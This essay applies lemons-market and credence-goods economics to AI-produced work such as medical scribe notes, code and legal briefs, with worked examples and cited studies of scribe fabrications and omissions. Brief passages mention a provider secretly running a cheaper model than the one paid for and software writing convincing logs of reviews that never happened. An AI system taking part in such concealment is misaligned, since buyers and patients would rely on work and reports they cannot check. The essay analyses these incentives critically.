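# Markets for lemons when buyers cannot detect the errors in AI-produced work

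## What buyers of AI-produced work can and cannot see

In a market for lemons, buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones when they pay, so sellers of good products struggle to get a price that covers their costs. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be bad). The same problem can arise with work that AI systems produce, where a lemon is a piece of work whose low quality the buyer cannot see when paying for it. AI systems now draft code, legal arguments, medical notes and research reports for far less than careful human work costs, and buyers often have no practical way to find the errors.

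A woman sees her family doctor about a sore knee and mentions, near the end, that she gets out of breath on the stairs. An AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, records the sore knee but leaves out the breathlessness. The doctor skims the draft, which reads well, and signs it. The patient is invented, but the omission comes from *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), which warns that the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed the symptom.

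A software company made the draft, and the doctor turned it into a medical record by signing it. The clinic paid for both the software and the doctor's time. Sometimes more parties are involved. In Ontario, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the health ministry started and partly funded the scribe program, the procurement agency Supply Ontario approved the vendors, and health professionals could then buy from the approved list. Other clinicians and billing coders rely on the finished note. Patients also use their records for disability claims, insurance reviews and lawsuits, according to MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’*. If the breathlessness was an early sign of heart failure, the patient suffers a third-party harm, because she neither made the note nor bought it.

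Other kinds of work involve the same chain of tool maker, professional, client and third party. For example, a contractor uses an AI coding tool to write a booking system for a hotel, and the third parties are the guests whose card numbers the system stores. "Buyer" means anyone who pays for the work or relies on it, so the clinic and the next clinician are both buyers.

Careful work is work that a competent person did or fully checked, using any tools. If the doctor had compared the draft with her memory of the visit and added the missing symptom, the note would count as careful work even though software wrote most of it. Instead, she signed unchecked AI work, which is AI output that someone passes on without a review that could find its errors.

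Unchecked AI work can be good, but buyers have difficulty telling the good pieces from the bad ones. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and on many well-defined tasks their output is at least as good as a professional's. Human work has errors too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found material discrepancies in every one. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis* describes a study of about 20,000 annual checkups in which AI scribes documented more neuropsychiatric symptoms than human notes did, though the doctors who used them were less likely to diagnose or treat depression.

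### Search, experience and credence goods

How bad that difficulty gets depends on when the buyer can learn the quality. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before purchase, from experience goods, whose quality buyers learn by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Medical and legal advice are classic cases, and Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter also include the provision of software. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers of such goods still worry after the repair is done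 and the bill is paid.

Economists use "credence good" in two senses. Many mean a good whose buyer does not know what she needs but can tell whether the result works. A car owner, for example, can tell that her car runs again but not whether it needed a new gearbox. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, stress that the mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair, so he has both the knowledge and the motive to sell too much. Other economists mean a good whose buyer knows exactly what she wants but cannot tell, except at great expense, whether she got it. Organic food is the usual example. AI-produced work can raise either problem, but the second looks more common. A clinic, for instance, knows that it wants a complete and accurate note but cannot tell from the note whether it has one.

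Few pieces of work fall wholly into one of Nelson's categories. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition*, a 1980 survey in the *Journal of Business*, recommended applying the categories to a good's attributes instead of to the whole good, and AI-produced work is much easier to sort that way.

| Work | Visible on delivery | Comes out in use | May never come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Features, look of the interface | Crashes, slowness under real load | Security holes that nobody has yet exploited |
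| Legal brief | Length, format, quality of the prose | A false citation that the other side catches | A stronger precedent that the brief lacks |
| Medical note | Layout, readability | A wrong dose that a pharmacist queries | A symptom that the patient mentioned and the note lacks |
| Research report | Summary, charts, number of sources | A forecast that fails | Studies that the search missed |

Code is the clearest example of work whose quality buyers can see only in part. A hotel owner can try every button of a new booking system on the first day, and a busy weekend will show whether it copes with traffic. But the owner cannot tell from using the system whether an intruder could read the card numbers, because an insecure program that nobody has attacked looks the same to the owner as a secure one.

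The class also depends on who is buying. A bank with its own security staff can test the code for holes, but the hotel owner would have to hire someone and then judge that person's work too. The time, money and skill needed to check whether work is correct vary enormously, even within one document. Looking up a case that a brief cites takes minutes, while establishing that the brief overlooks no better case can take about as long as doing the research again. A mathematical proof written for a proof-checking program is among the easiest work to check and hardly has a lemons problem, because a computer can verify each step. Commissioned research is among the hardest. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Give No Credence to Lemons! Some Lessons in Market Research*, judging a market study takes so much technical and institutional knowledge that faulty work easily passes undetected.

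### Why errors in AI work are hard to see

Buyers used to be able to judge a document partly by its prose. Clear prose took time, and a writer who had spent that time had usually thought about the content too, so sloppy writing suggested sloppy work. Language models write clear prose just as easily when the content is wrong, so buyers can now infer much less from it. Slides on AI scribes published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describe notes that read coherently but often left out the reasons for choosing a test or ranking a diagnosis. The presenter, who works in rheumatology, does not use the scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that part is how the thinking gets done.

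AI-written notes may also convey false certainty. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion piece without data, argues that the software can turn a doctor's provisional impression into a settled plan, after which colleagues ask fewer follow-up questions and consider fewer alternative diagnoses. That is plausible, but clinicians can make the same mistake without the software. In the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues audited, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

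Errors in AI text come in two main kinds, fabrication (content with no basis) and omission (relevant content left out). A fabrication is at least on the page, where a reader may notice it. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports on a patient who found a drug-use claim in her medical letter and knew at once that it was false. Many fabrications are less striking and harder to spot. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of three commercial scribes, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations after telephone consultations. A later reader who did not know the visit was by phone would see an ordinary examination.

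Omissions are harder to spot, partly because the scribe is supposed to leave things out. According to KFF Health News, the program filters out small talk and arranges the rest into a clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. A good note is short, and nothing in it shows whether the software left out only a remark about the weather or also one about trouble climbing stairs, which it should have kept.

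Automated checking does not yet solve this, because AI judges often miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, differing only by one error, and asked AI judges to score them against the transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at ranking the flawed note lower when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers suggest this is because an omission "leaves no text to point at". Performance improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

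People may not share machine judges' difficulty in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. A doctor who was in the room can also compare the note with memory, but the next clinician usually has only the note.

An error may also cause harm long after the doctor signs the note. Sorin and Klang describe how another doctor can then copy the note forward, a referral can summarize it, a wrong dose can reappear in the next medication list, and another AI tool can take all of this as input. By the time the patient is ill, several documents agree with one another and nobody remembers which came first. A buyer who never connects the harm with the note has no reason to complain, so the vendor never receives a complaint that might have led to a fix.

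Doctors, meanwhile, notice the benefits of an AI scribe the same day. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told JMIR that a scribe let him make eye contact with patients and got him home half an hour earlier. These gains are real, but they are the only part of the purchase that a doctor can observe without effort, which makes the doctor more likely to buy.

### Who lacks which information

The professional, the client and the third party lack different pieces of information about the AI's work, so a remedy for one of them may not help the others.

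The professional does not know how good the tool is. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) argues that vendors have little reason to help, because many scribes fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, so no regulator demands a robust safety evaluation, and publishing safety data brings little commercial value. A vendor may also change the product after purchase by updating the underlying model. Even *One note in three*, an audit of three products, could not get a version number for any of them and had to identify what it had tested by date. In Ontario a public agency did some of the evaluating on doctors' behalf, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that a vendor could score zero for the accuracy of its notes and still win approval. Vendors also produced their test notes offline, and the only assurance that nobody had edited them was a signed statement. In Healthy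 Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, some doctors who use scribes themselves considered this reliance on vendors' unverified claims a bigger problem than the fabrications that made the headlines.

Published test scores are of limited help to buyers. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of markets for AI systems, includes lemons that match the good systems on measured accuracy but are worse on another dimension of quality. A professional who compared only accuracy scores could not tell the two apart.

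A client cannot tell from a professional's signature whether the professional checked the work for five minutes or five seconds. Guidelines directed Ontario's doctors to review the drafts produced by AI scribe systems, but the systems did not require doctors to attest that they had done so. The Auditor General recommended adding that step. An attestation would give the clinic a record and might make doctors more careful, but it would not show how closely they had read the draft. Even a perfect tool would leave the client uncertain about the work, because the client cannot see which tool the professional used or what the professional changed.

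The third party knows neither how good the tool is nor whether anyone checked its output. She also has no contract with the tool maker and no price to bargain over, so she cannot respond as a dissatisfied buyer would. Unlike the hotel guest, who never sees the code, patients took part in the consultation and may know better than anyone what they said. That helps only those who read their records, as the woman in Gefen's story did.

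### Adverse selection, moral hazard and silent degradation

Adverse selection, the mechanism in Akerlof's model, is a change in who sells when buyers lack information about quality. If clinics cannot distinguish a documentation service that checks every note from one that forwards raw AI output, they will pay both the same price, based on average quality. The careful service has higher costs, so it eventually leaves the market. This happens even if no seller cheats.

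Moral hazard is a change in how the same seller behaves. For example, a doctor who used to check every draft starts to skim because she is tired and nobody can see the difference. She stays in business with the same licence and charges the same fee. One form of moral hazard is undertreatment, in which an expert supplies less than the client's problem needs.

Either process can end in silent degradation, in which true quality falls but the price and the quality that buyers measure do not. A clinic might track how long notes take, how many doctors finish on time and how satisfied they are. None of these measures would change if more symptoms went missing from the notes. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial of two AI scribes that found some improvement in measures of burnout alongside clinically significant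 inaccuracies. A clinic that tracked only burnout would have seen an improvement even if the notes were worse than the ones doctors would have written themselves. The trial does not show whether they were, because it collected its reports of errors by survey and did not audit the notes.

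## Theory: how hidden quality drives out careful work

### Akerlof's argument

In many markets, buyers cannot judge the single item in front of them, so they judge it by the average quality of its kind. Akerlof (1970) argued in *The Market for "Lemons"* that this gives sellers an incentive to cut quality. A seller who does so keeps the whole saving, while the damage is spread over everyone else. Improving a product raises the average only a little, and every other seller shares the benefit even though the improver alone bears the cost. Akerlof therefore expected both average quality and the size of the market to shrink.

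Akerlof used cars as the example because they are easy to picture. The buyer of a new car does not know whether it is a lemon but has a good idea after driving it for a while. A stranger cannot tell, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, while owners of lemons are happy to sell, so most of the cars on offer are lemons. Akerlof compared this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, but noted that people can presumably tell good coins from bad ones, whereas only the seller knows the quality of a used car.

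In the extreme case, nobody trades. Suppose the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car could then be sold at a price that benefits both sides, but at a single price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5 in quality, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. Lowering the price does not help, because owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at 3*p*/4, less than the price.

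This argument depends on several conditions. Sellers must know more than buyers about each item, and buyers must know the average quality. Good and bad items must sell at the same price, and owners of good ones must be free to keep them. Sellers must also be unable to prove quality. Akerlof's remedies all address this last condition. Guarantees move the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller. Brand names, including those of hotel and restaurant chains, let disappointed customers punish the seller by shopping elsewhere. Licences, such as those of doctors and lawyers, certify a level of skill.

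### The same argument with AI work

Suppose that hotels order payment pages for their websites. A careful page costs the developer 600 dollars to make and is worth 1,000 to the hotel. An unchecked AI page costs 20 and is worth 400 on average, because it is more likely to break down. Hotels cannot tell the two apart, but they know that a share *q* of developers is careful. If hotels compete for developers, they will bid the price up to the average value of a page:

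price = 1,000*q* + 400(1 − *q*) = 400 + 600*q*

A careful developer needs a price of at least 600 per page, so careful developers stay only if their share of the market, *q*, is at least one third. When half of all developers are careful, the price is 700. A careful developer then makes a profit of 100 per page, while one who delivers unchecked work makes 680. When only 30% are careful, the price is 580 and careful developers lose 20 on every page. Once they leave, the price drops to 400.

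This market survives, unlike Akerlof's car market, but careful pages disappear from it. Hotels keep buying pages that are worth 400 and cost 20 to make, so someone who counted only sales would not notice the problem. A hotel willing to pay 900 for a careful page and a developer willing to make it for 700 can no longer do business, because the hotel has no reason to believe the developer. Akerlof counted such lost business as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

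Careful developers have different costs, and those with the highest costs leave first, as Cao (2026) notes in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, using a model with the same pricing rule. For example, a market might have five careful developers, with costs of 500, 550, 600, 650 and 700, and five sellers of unchecked AI pages. The price is 700, so everyone can stay until two more sellers of unchecked pages arrive.

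| Careful developers | All developers | Price | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 650 | The one with costs of 700 |
| 4 | 11 | 618 | The one with costs of 650 |
| 3 | 10 | 580 | The one with costs of 600 |
| 2 | 9 | 533 | The one with costs of 550 |
| 1 | 8 | 475 | The one with costs of 500 |
| 0 | 7 | 400 | Nobody |

If only one unchecked seller had arrived, careful developers would have stopped leaving when three remained and the price was 600. A small change in the number of unchecked sellers can therefore determine whether the market loses some careful work or all of it.

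### Why the spread of quality matters

In Akerlof's model, buyers consider only average quality. Zhang, Zhou and Sun (July 2026) showed in *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* that two markets with the same average quality can have very different outcomes. In their model, quality is measured in money, and buyers pay at most a fixed multiple of the average. Sellers whose quality exceeds that limit leave, which lowers both the average and the limit. This repeats until no more sellers want to leave.

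Suppose the average page is worth 700 and buyers will pay up to 1.2 times the average, or 840. If all pages are worth between 600 and 800, no seller leaves. If their values are spread evenly between 400 and 1,000, sellers whose pages are worth more than 840 leave, and the average drops to 620. Buyers will then pay at most 744, which drives out more sellers and lowers the average to 572. The average eventually settles at 500.

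Zhang and colleagues prove that the fall in any one round is smaller than the variance of quality divided by the gap between the buyers' limit and the average. In the wide market above, the variance is 30,000 and the gap is 140, so the first fall must be less than about 214, and it is in fact 80. A larger variance allows a faster decline but does not guarantee one. In the bell-shaped distributions the researchers use as a benchmark, more spread also lowers the level at which the market settles.

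They also calculate how much buyers must be willing to pay to prevent a complete collapse. If quality can fall to zero, buyers must be willing to pay more than twice the average quality. Akerlof's buyers would pay only one and a half times the average, so his market disappeared. If quality cannot fall below some positive minimum, paying slightly more than the average is enough to keep the market above that minimum.

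The model does not include AI, which could help or hurt careful sellers in a real market. Tools that mainly improve the worst work help them by narrowing the spread in quality and raising the minimum. If tools instead add polished but badly wrong work, the spread widens and the minimum falls, which hurts careful sellers even if average quality stays the same.

### When every seller can switch in secret

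Economists and lawyers were applying the lemons model to AI output before most professionals used AI. *AI-generated lemons*, which draws on research up to 2023, considered scientific journals and social media, where very cheap text might crowd out better writing. De Cooman (2025), in *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion*, applied the model to art. In that market, a lemon is a machine-made picture that someone passes off as human-made, however beautiful it is, because much of a picture's price depends on who made it. De Cooman proposes a rule of origin like those customs officers use. A label of origin would help less with a hotel's payment page, because the hotel does not much care whether a person or a program wrote the code, and a careful developer may have used AI for nearly all of it.

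These applications are mostly about which producers survive. But the same developer can test one page thoroughly and deliver the next as AI code they haven't read. Akerlof's car owners could not choose quality in this way, because chance determined how good each car was. *A Market for Lemons*, a classroom version of the model, is closer to the developer's situation because it describes sellers who are tempted to skimp on quality when buyers cannot see it.

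The temptation to substitute AI for careful work when buyers cannot tell the difference is a moral hazard problem. Moral hazard is a closer model of AI substitution than adverse selection because nearly every professional now has access to AI. Careful work can therefore disappear even if no firm enters or leaves the market. Licensing also helps less against moral hazard than against adverse selection, because a licence shows that a lawyer is able to check a brief, but not that she checked a particular one.

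Suppose each developer chooses the method in secret and all pages sell at the same price *p*. A careful developer earns *p* − 600, and one who delivers unchecked work earns *p* − 20. Switching to unchecked work saves 580 at any price, so paying everyone more for a single job does not keep anyone careful. Even if all the others are careful and the price is 1,000, each developer gains by switching. Once all have switched and hotels have realized it, the price is 400 and each developer earns 380, slightly less than the 400 each would earn if they could all commit to careful work.

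A penalty can stop this if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the seller's loss when caught, exceeds 580. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, 2025) uses the same product of detection probability and fine in a model of people who manipulate signals about their work. If a developer who is caught loses 10,000 in damages and future business, hotels need to catch more than 5.8% of unchecked pages. If the loss is 2,000, they need to catch more than 29%, and if it is 500, even catching every one is not enough.

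AI raises the detection rate needed to prevent skimping. Suppose that before AI the cheapest way to cut corners was to write a rushed page for 400. That saved 200, so with the same loss of 10,000, a detection rate of 2% was enough to prevent it. Unchecked AI work now costs 20, so the rate has to be almost three times as high, even though developers are no less honest than before.

Two complications raise the required detection rate further. Hotels may sometimes blame careful developers for faults they did not cause. Deterrence depends on how much skipping the checks raises a developer's chance of a penalty, so if careful developers face the penalty on 2% of their pages, those who skip the checks must face it on more than 7.8%. People who work in teams may also share the loss. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 1982 model by the economist Bengt Holmström in which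 each team member bears the full cost of her own effort but receives only part of the return, so everyone does too little. If four partners split the loss of 10,000 equally, one who skips the checks saves time worth 580 and risks only 2,500, so deterring her takes a detection rate of 23.2%.

But 5.8% is not a high rate, and AI might help buyers reach it. In Zhang's model, AI systems produce signals about who is competent and who is making an effort, and both adverse selection and moral hazard shrink as those signals become more accurate. Existing checkers are far from accurate, but deterrence does not require them to be. Even Fox and colleagues' 36.9% detection rate for omissions in medical notes would be enough if a buyer ran the check, rarely accused careful sellers, and could make a seller pay 10,000 for each discovery. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet in most markets.

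An AI company may also secretly give the developer a cheaper model than the developer paid for. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) describes a healthcare provider that pays a fixed price per token (a short piece of text) to have an advanced model summarize medical notes. The AI company can increase its profit by running a cheaper model instead, and because outputs vary at random, the provider may never be sure that the company did so.

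*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that paying only for good results can fail to make a provider use the better model when customers are free to leave. In its benchmark data for two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, while Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run. If a customer pays per success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives one payment either way, and the weaker model earns it at little more than a third of the expected cost. A contract that pays only for an unbroken run of successes fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider can then never collect anything and again prefers the cheaper model.

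Velasevic and colleagues solve this by tying the payment to a running statistical test of which model probably produced the results. Their contracts work no matter when the customer leaves, but cost more when the two models are harder to tell apart. The contracts also require a quality score for each batch of work, which a buyer of a medical note or a payment page tends to lack.

### Who loses from the switch

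A careful page is worth 1,000 to the hotel and costs the developer 600, which leaves a surplus of 400 for them to divide. An unchecked page leaves a surplus of 380. As long as hotels know what they are buying, the two sides together lose only 20 per page when careful work disappears, so neither has much reason to try to bring it back.

The loss grows when unchecked work also harms people outside the deal. Suppose that unchecked pages leak more card numbers and cost the hotel's guests an average of 300 per page more than careful pages do. The surplus from unchecked work then falls from 380 to 80, compared with 400 for careful work. The guests bear 300 of the 320 lost, though they had no say in the choice.

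By the same arithmetic, if nobody outside the deal is harmed, unchecked AI work is the better choice when it is worth more than 420, because 420 minus the cost of 20 equals the 400 that careful work yields. At a value of 500, switching to it adds 80 per page, even though it is worth only half as much as careful work and even if developers switch in secret. If it causes an extra 300 of harm to guests, it must be worth more than 720. Only the difference in harm between the two kinds of work counts, since careful people make mistakes too. If the AI pages leaked fewer card numbers than careful ones, the threshold would drop below 420.

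The strongest AI systems of 2026 have probably already passed the threshold for many well-defined tasks, and nobody should want the old method back for those tasks. But buyers who cannot see quality also cannot easily tell which tasks these are.

### When buyers still believe that the work is careful

So far the hotels, like Akerlof's buyers, have known the average quality of what they buy, and they could at least tell from the falling price that something was wrong. If they wrongly believe that every page is still done carefully, they cannot detect the problem from the price.

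Suppose the customary fee is 700. With careful work, the developer earns 100 and the hotel gains 300. If the developer secretly switches, he earns 680, while the hotel pays 700 for a page worth 400 and loses 300. Their combined surplus still falls by only 20, but the hotel is 600 worse off and the developer 580 better off. Developers who remain careful still earn 100, so falling prices do not force them out, but they forgo the extra 580 that their competitors earn by switching.

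Silent degradation therefore requires that the expected penalty be smaller than the saving from switching, which is 580 here, and that buyers' estimate of quality stay the same while true quality falls. These conditions tend to occur together, because when nobody discovers an error, the seller incurs no penalty and buyers have no reason to lower their estimate.

Some developers might instead use their savings to undercut the rest. Even a hotel that knows careful work costs 600 may not see an offer of 500 as a warning, because it has heard, correctly, that AI makes programming cheaper and assumes this explains the discount. It expects to gain 500 but loses 100. Careful developers cannot match the offer, so they leave after all, and the hotel thinks the market has become more efficient.

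Mistaken beliefs of this kind can last a long time. *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) describes people who value worthless actions because they misread cause and effect in what they observe. In one of its models, quacks treat patients who would do just as well without treatment, and they gain grateful customers because some patients recover anyway. Makers of patent medicines prospered in the United States for roughly 150 years with products that routinely failed to work as advertised. A hotel whose payment page has a security flaw is in a similar position until an intruder finds it, because the page works every day and the owner credits the developer.

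### Whether reputation protects quality

The main objection to this argument is that developers want to be hired again. A hotel that discovers a bad page will hire another developer and warn others, so a sensible developer will not risk their reputation to save 580.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing future sales is enough to keep sellers honest. They assumed conditions that favor reputation: buyers know who made each product, everyone hears about any cheating before the next purchase, and a cheater cannot return to the industry under a new name. Even then, reputation fails if the price only just covers the cost of good work, because the seller has no future profits to lose. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". Competing firms may spend the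 expected premium on an expensive sign or advertising, for example, which would become worthless if the firm cheated and lost its customers.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the prices that would keep sellers honest. The formula in the 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, is short:

premium = *r* × (cost of good work − cost of the worst work that can be sold)

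Here *r* is the interest rate over the time between purchases. If a hotel group orders a page every month and the monthly rate is 1%, the premium is 1% of 580, or 5.80. A developer who cheats gains 580 once but loses 5.80 every month afterwards, a loss with a present value of exactly 580. So a price of 605.80 keeps the developer careful, and the objection looks very strong.

That result assumes that hotels notice every lapse within a month. If they notice only with probability *d*, Shapiro's working paper shows that *r* becomes *r*/*d*. The premium rises to 58 if they notice one lapse in ten, and to 580 if they notice one in a hundred, which would bring the price to 1,180, more than the page is worth. Delay also raises the premium, to about 156 if every lapse comes to light but takes two years. Shapiro lists safety features among the things customers find difficult to assess even after purchase.

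Buyers may also refuse to pay the premium. Klein and Leffler point out that it can exceed what the buyer gains from better quality, in which case nobody supplies the better product. Suppose a hotel can openly buy an unchecked page for its cost of 20 and gain 380. It will then pay at most 620 for a careful one, which limits the premium to 20, so reputation works only if hotels notice at least 29% of lapses. The harm to guests does not change this limit, because the hotel decides whether to pay for careful work and gains at most 20 from it, even though the total benefit to everyone affected may be 320.

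Reputation also deters some kinds of error more than others. Cao argues that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs before filing them because courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that do not exist. Opponents have every reason to expose a false citation. Omitting the best precedent carries no comparable risk, because the opponent has no wish to point it out and the client does not know it exists. Rogerson (1980) studied reputation among buyers who can misjudge a product even after using it, as such a client usually can. A lawyer who cares about her reputation may therefore check every citation but skip the research needed to find the best precedent.

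Even when buyers find out quality quickly, as they do by tasting a melon, sellers do not always think a reputation is worth building. *Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2025) studied watermelon markets in China and found that sellers knew much more about quality than buyers did, and that better melons fetched no premium. In an experiment in these markets, described in an earlier version of the paper (Bai, 2021), customers were slow to trust quality stickers. A newer labelling technology helped them learn, but for small sellers the extra profit did not cover its fixed cost. All the markets returned to how they had worked before when the experiment ended.

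## Theory: why clients of experts can be underserved without knowing it

The hotels in the last section knew they wanted a careful page but could not tell whether they had one. Many clients of experts do not even know what they need. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company whose database keeps crashing. The company cannot tell whether it needs a quick adjustment or a costly upgrade, and it has to ask a consultant who sells both. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built the standard model of such markets, in which the same expert diagnoses the problem and supplies the service.

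In the model, a client's problem is either big or small. A thorough service solves both kinds, while a cheap one solves only small problems. The expert learns which kind the client has, but the client does not, so the expert can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means supplying the cheap service for a big problem, as when a lawyer adapts a standard brief to a case that turns on an unsettled point of law. Overtreatment means supplying the thorough service for a small problem, as when a consultant rebuilds a database that needed one changed setting. Overcharging means supplying the cheap service when it is enough but billing for the thorough one, as when a doctor glances at a harmless rash and bills for a full examination.

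Overtreatment wastes work, while overcharging only moves money from the client to the expert, at least until clients put off check-ups because of the bills. Clients are usually content after either one, because their problem has gone away. In the model, only an undertreated client later learns what she needed and what she got.

### A game with numbers

Dulleck and colleagues turned the model into a game for laboratory experiments. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) used a version in which experts without clients earn nothing, and worked out what self-interested players would do.

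Four experts compete for four clients. Each client has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and solving it is worth 10 to her. The thorough service costs the expert 6 and the cheap one costs 2. Experts post a price for each service, in whole numbers, and each client either picks an expert or stays away and keeps 1.6. A client who picks an expert must accept and pay for the service, even if it fails. If all experts were honest, the average service would cost 4 and produce a gain of 6, or 24 for the four clients together, which is the most any arrangement can produce.

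With no rules, an expert can bill the higher of the two posted prices whatever he supplies, so he always supplies the cheap service. Clients foresee this and expect a solution half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so they would rather stay away than pay more than 3.4. The highest whole-number price they will accept is 3, which leaves the expert a profit of 1. A rival who charged 2 would earn nothing. Clients gain 2 on average, and total income is 12, half of what is possible. Clients with small problems gain 7, while those with big ones lose 3 and still have the problem.

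Competition keeps this market open but does not improve the service. In one of Dulleck and colleagues' versions, each client faces a single expert, who can earn 1.6 by staying out of the market. Trading would earn the expert a profit of only 1, so nobody trades.

Verifiability means the client can confirm which service the expert supplied, though not whether she needed it. The expert must then bill for what he did, and his choice of service depends on his profit margins. If he charges 3 for the cheap service and 7 for the thorough one, he earns 1 from either and has no reason to supply the wrong one. If he charged 8 for the thorough service, he would earn more from it and supply it to everyone. If he charged 6, he would earn nothing from it and supply only the cheap one. Clients can work this out from the posted prices. An expert who charges 3 and 7 leaves them an average gain of 5, compared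 with 3 from the best offer that leads to overtreatment and 2 from the best that leads to undertreatment. Experts with equal margins therefore win all the clients.

Liability obliges the expert to solve the problem. He supplies the thorough service for big problems and the cheap one for small problems, at an average cost of 4. Because clients cannot see which service they got, he always bills the higher price, and competition pushes that price down to 5. Clients with small problems pay 5 for a service that cost 2, but they knew the price in advance, and it would also have covered the thorough service if their problem had been big.

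| Rule | Price | Big problems | Client's average gain | Expert's profit per client | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Unsolved | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 (cheap) or 7 (thorough) | Solved | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 | Solved | 5 | 1 | 24 |

In theory, either rule is enough, but verifiability depends on more delicate assumptions and did little good when people played the game. With equal margins, experts gain nothing from either cheating or being honest, so the prediction requires them to be honest anyway. It also requires clients to know what each service costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption.

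### Unchecked AI work as the cheap service

Unchecked AI work resembles the cheap service in this game, because it is adequate for routine cases but not for hard ones. Careful work resembles the thorough service, which costs more and handles both. Clients do not know which kind of case they have, like the patient in the opening example, who thought she had come about her knee.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of the cheap service from 2 to almost nothing, while the thorough one still costs 6. With no rules, the price falls to 1 and total income rises from 12 to 20, so clients gain from AI even in the worst version of the market. But half of them still have an unsolved problem, and honest experts could now produce a total income of 28.

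Verifiability, meanwhile, keeps experts honest only if prices follow costs. The price of the cheap service should fall from 3 to 1 to keep the margins equal. If prices stay at 3 and 7 by custom, an expert earns 3 from unchecked AI work and 1 from careful work. Honesty used to earn as much as undertreatment at these prices, but now it earns less, and clients who do not know how far costs have fallen see nothing wrong with the prices.

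The damage depends on the share of cases that are hard. If better AI reduces that share from a half to a tenth, a market with no rules produces a total gain of 28 out of a possible 30.4 at the original costs. Giving everyone the cheap service is better than giving everyone the thorough one whenever fewer than 40% of cases are hard. These figures count only the client's own loss. If each unsolved problem also costs other people 100, the market where a tenth of cases are hard produces an average gain of 7 per client and an average harm to others of 10.

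### What the rules would mean for a brief, a note or a program

Mechanics can let customers verify a repair by handing over the broken part, and restorers of historic cars photograph each step. For AI-assisted work, the equivalent would be evidence that the work was checked.

| Work | Verifiability: the client can confirm that | Liability: the expert pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Legal brief | The lawyer read the cited cases and searched for others | The client loses because the brief lacked a precedent that careful research would have found |
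| Medical note | The doctor compared the draft with a recording of the visit | A patient comes to harm because the note lacked a symptom |
| Program | A competent person reviewed the code and tested its security | An intruder gets in through a flaw that a review would have found |

Such evidence is weaker than the evidence of a broken gearbox, because software can write a convincing log of a review that never happened. Even when a security report is genuine, a hotel owner may not understand it.

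How experts charge matters as much as the evidence. A lawyer who bills by the hour and has more work than time earns the same from an hour on any case, and so has no reason to skimp. But one with too little work gains by doing more than a case needs. If clients cannot verify the hours, AI makes overcharging easy, because a lawyer can produce a draft in ten minutes and bill for six hours.

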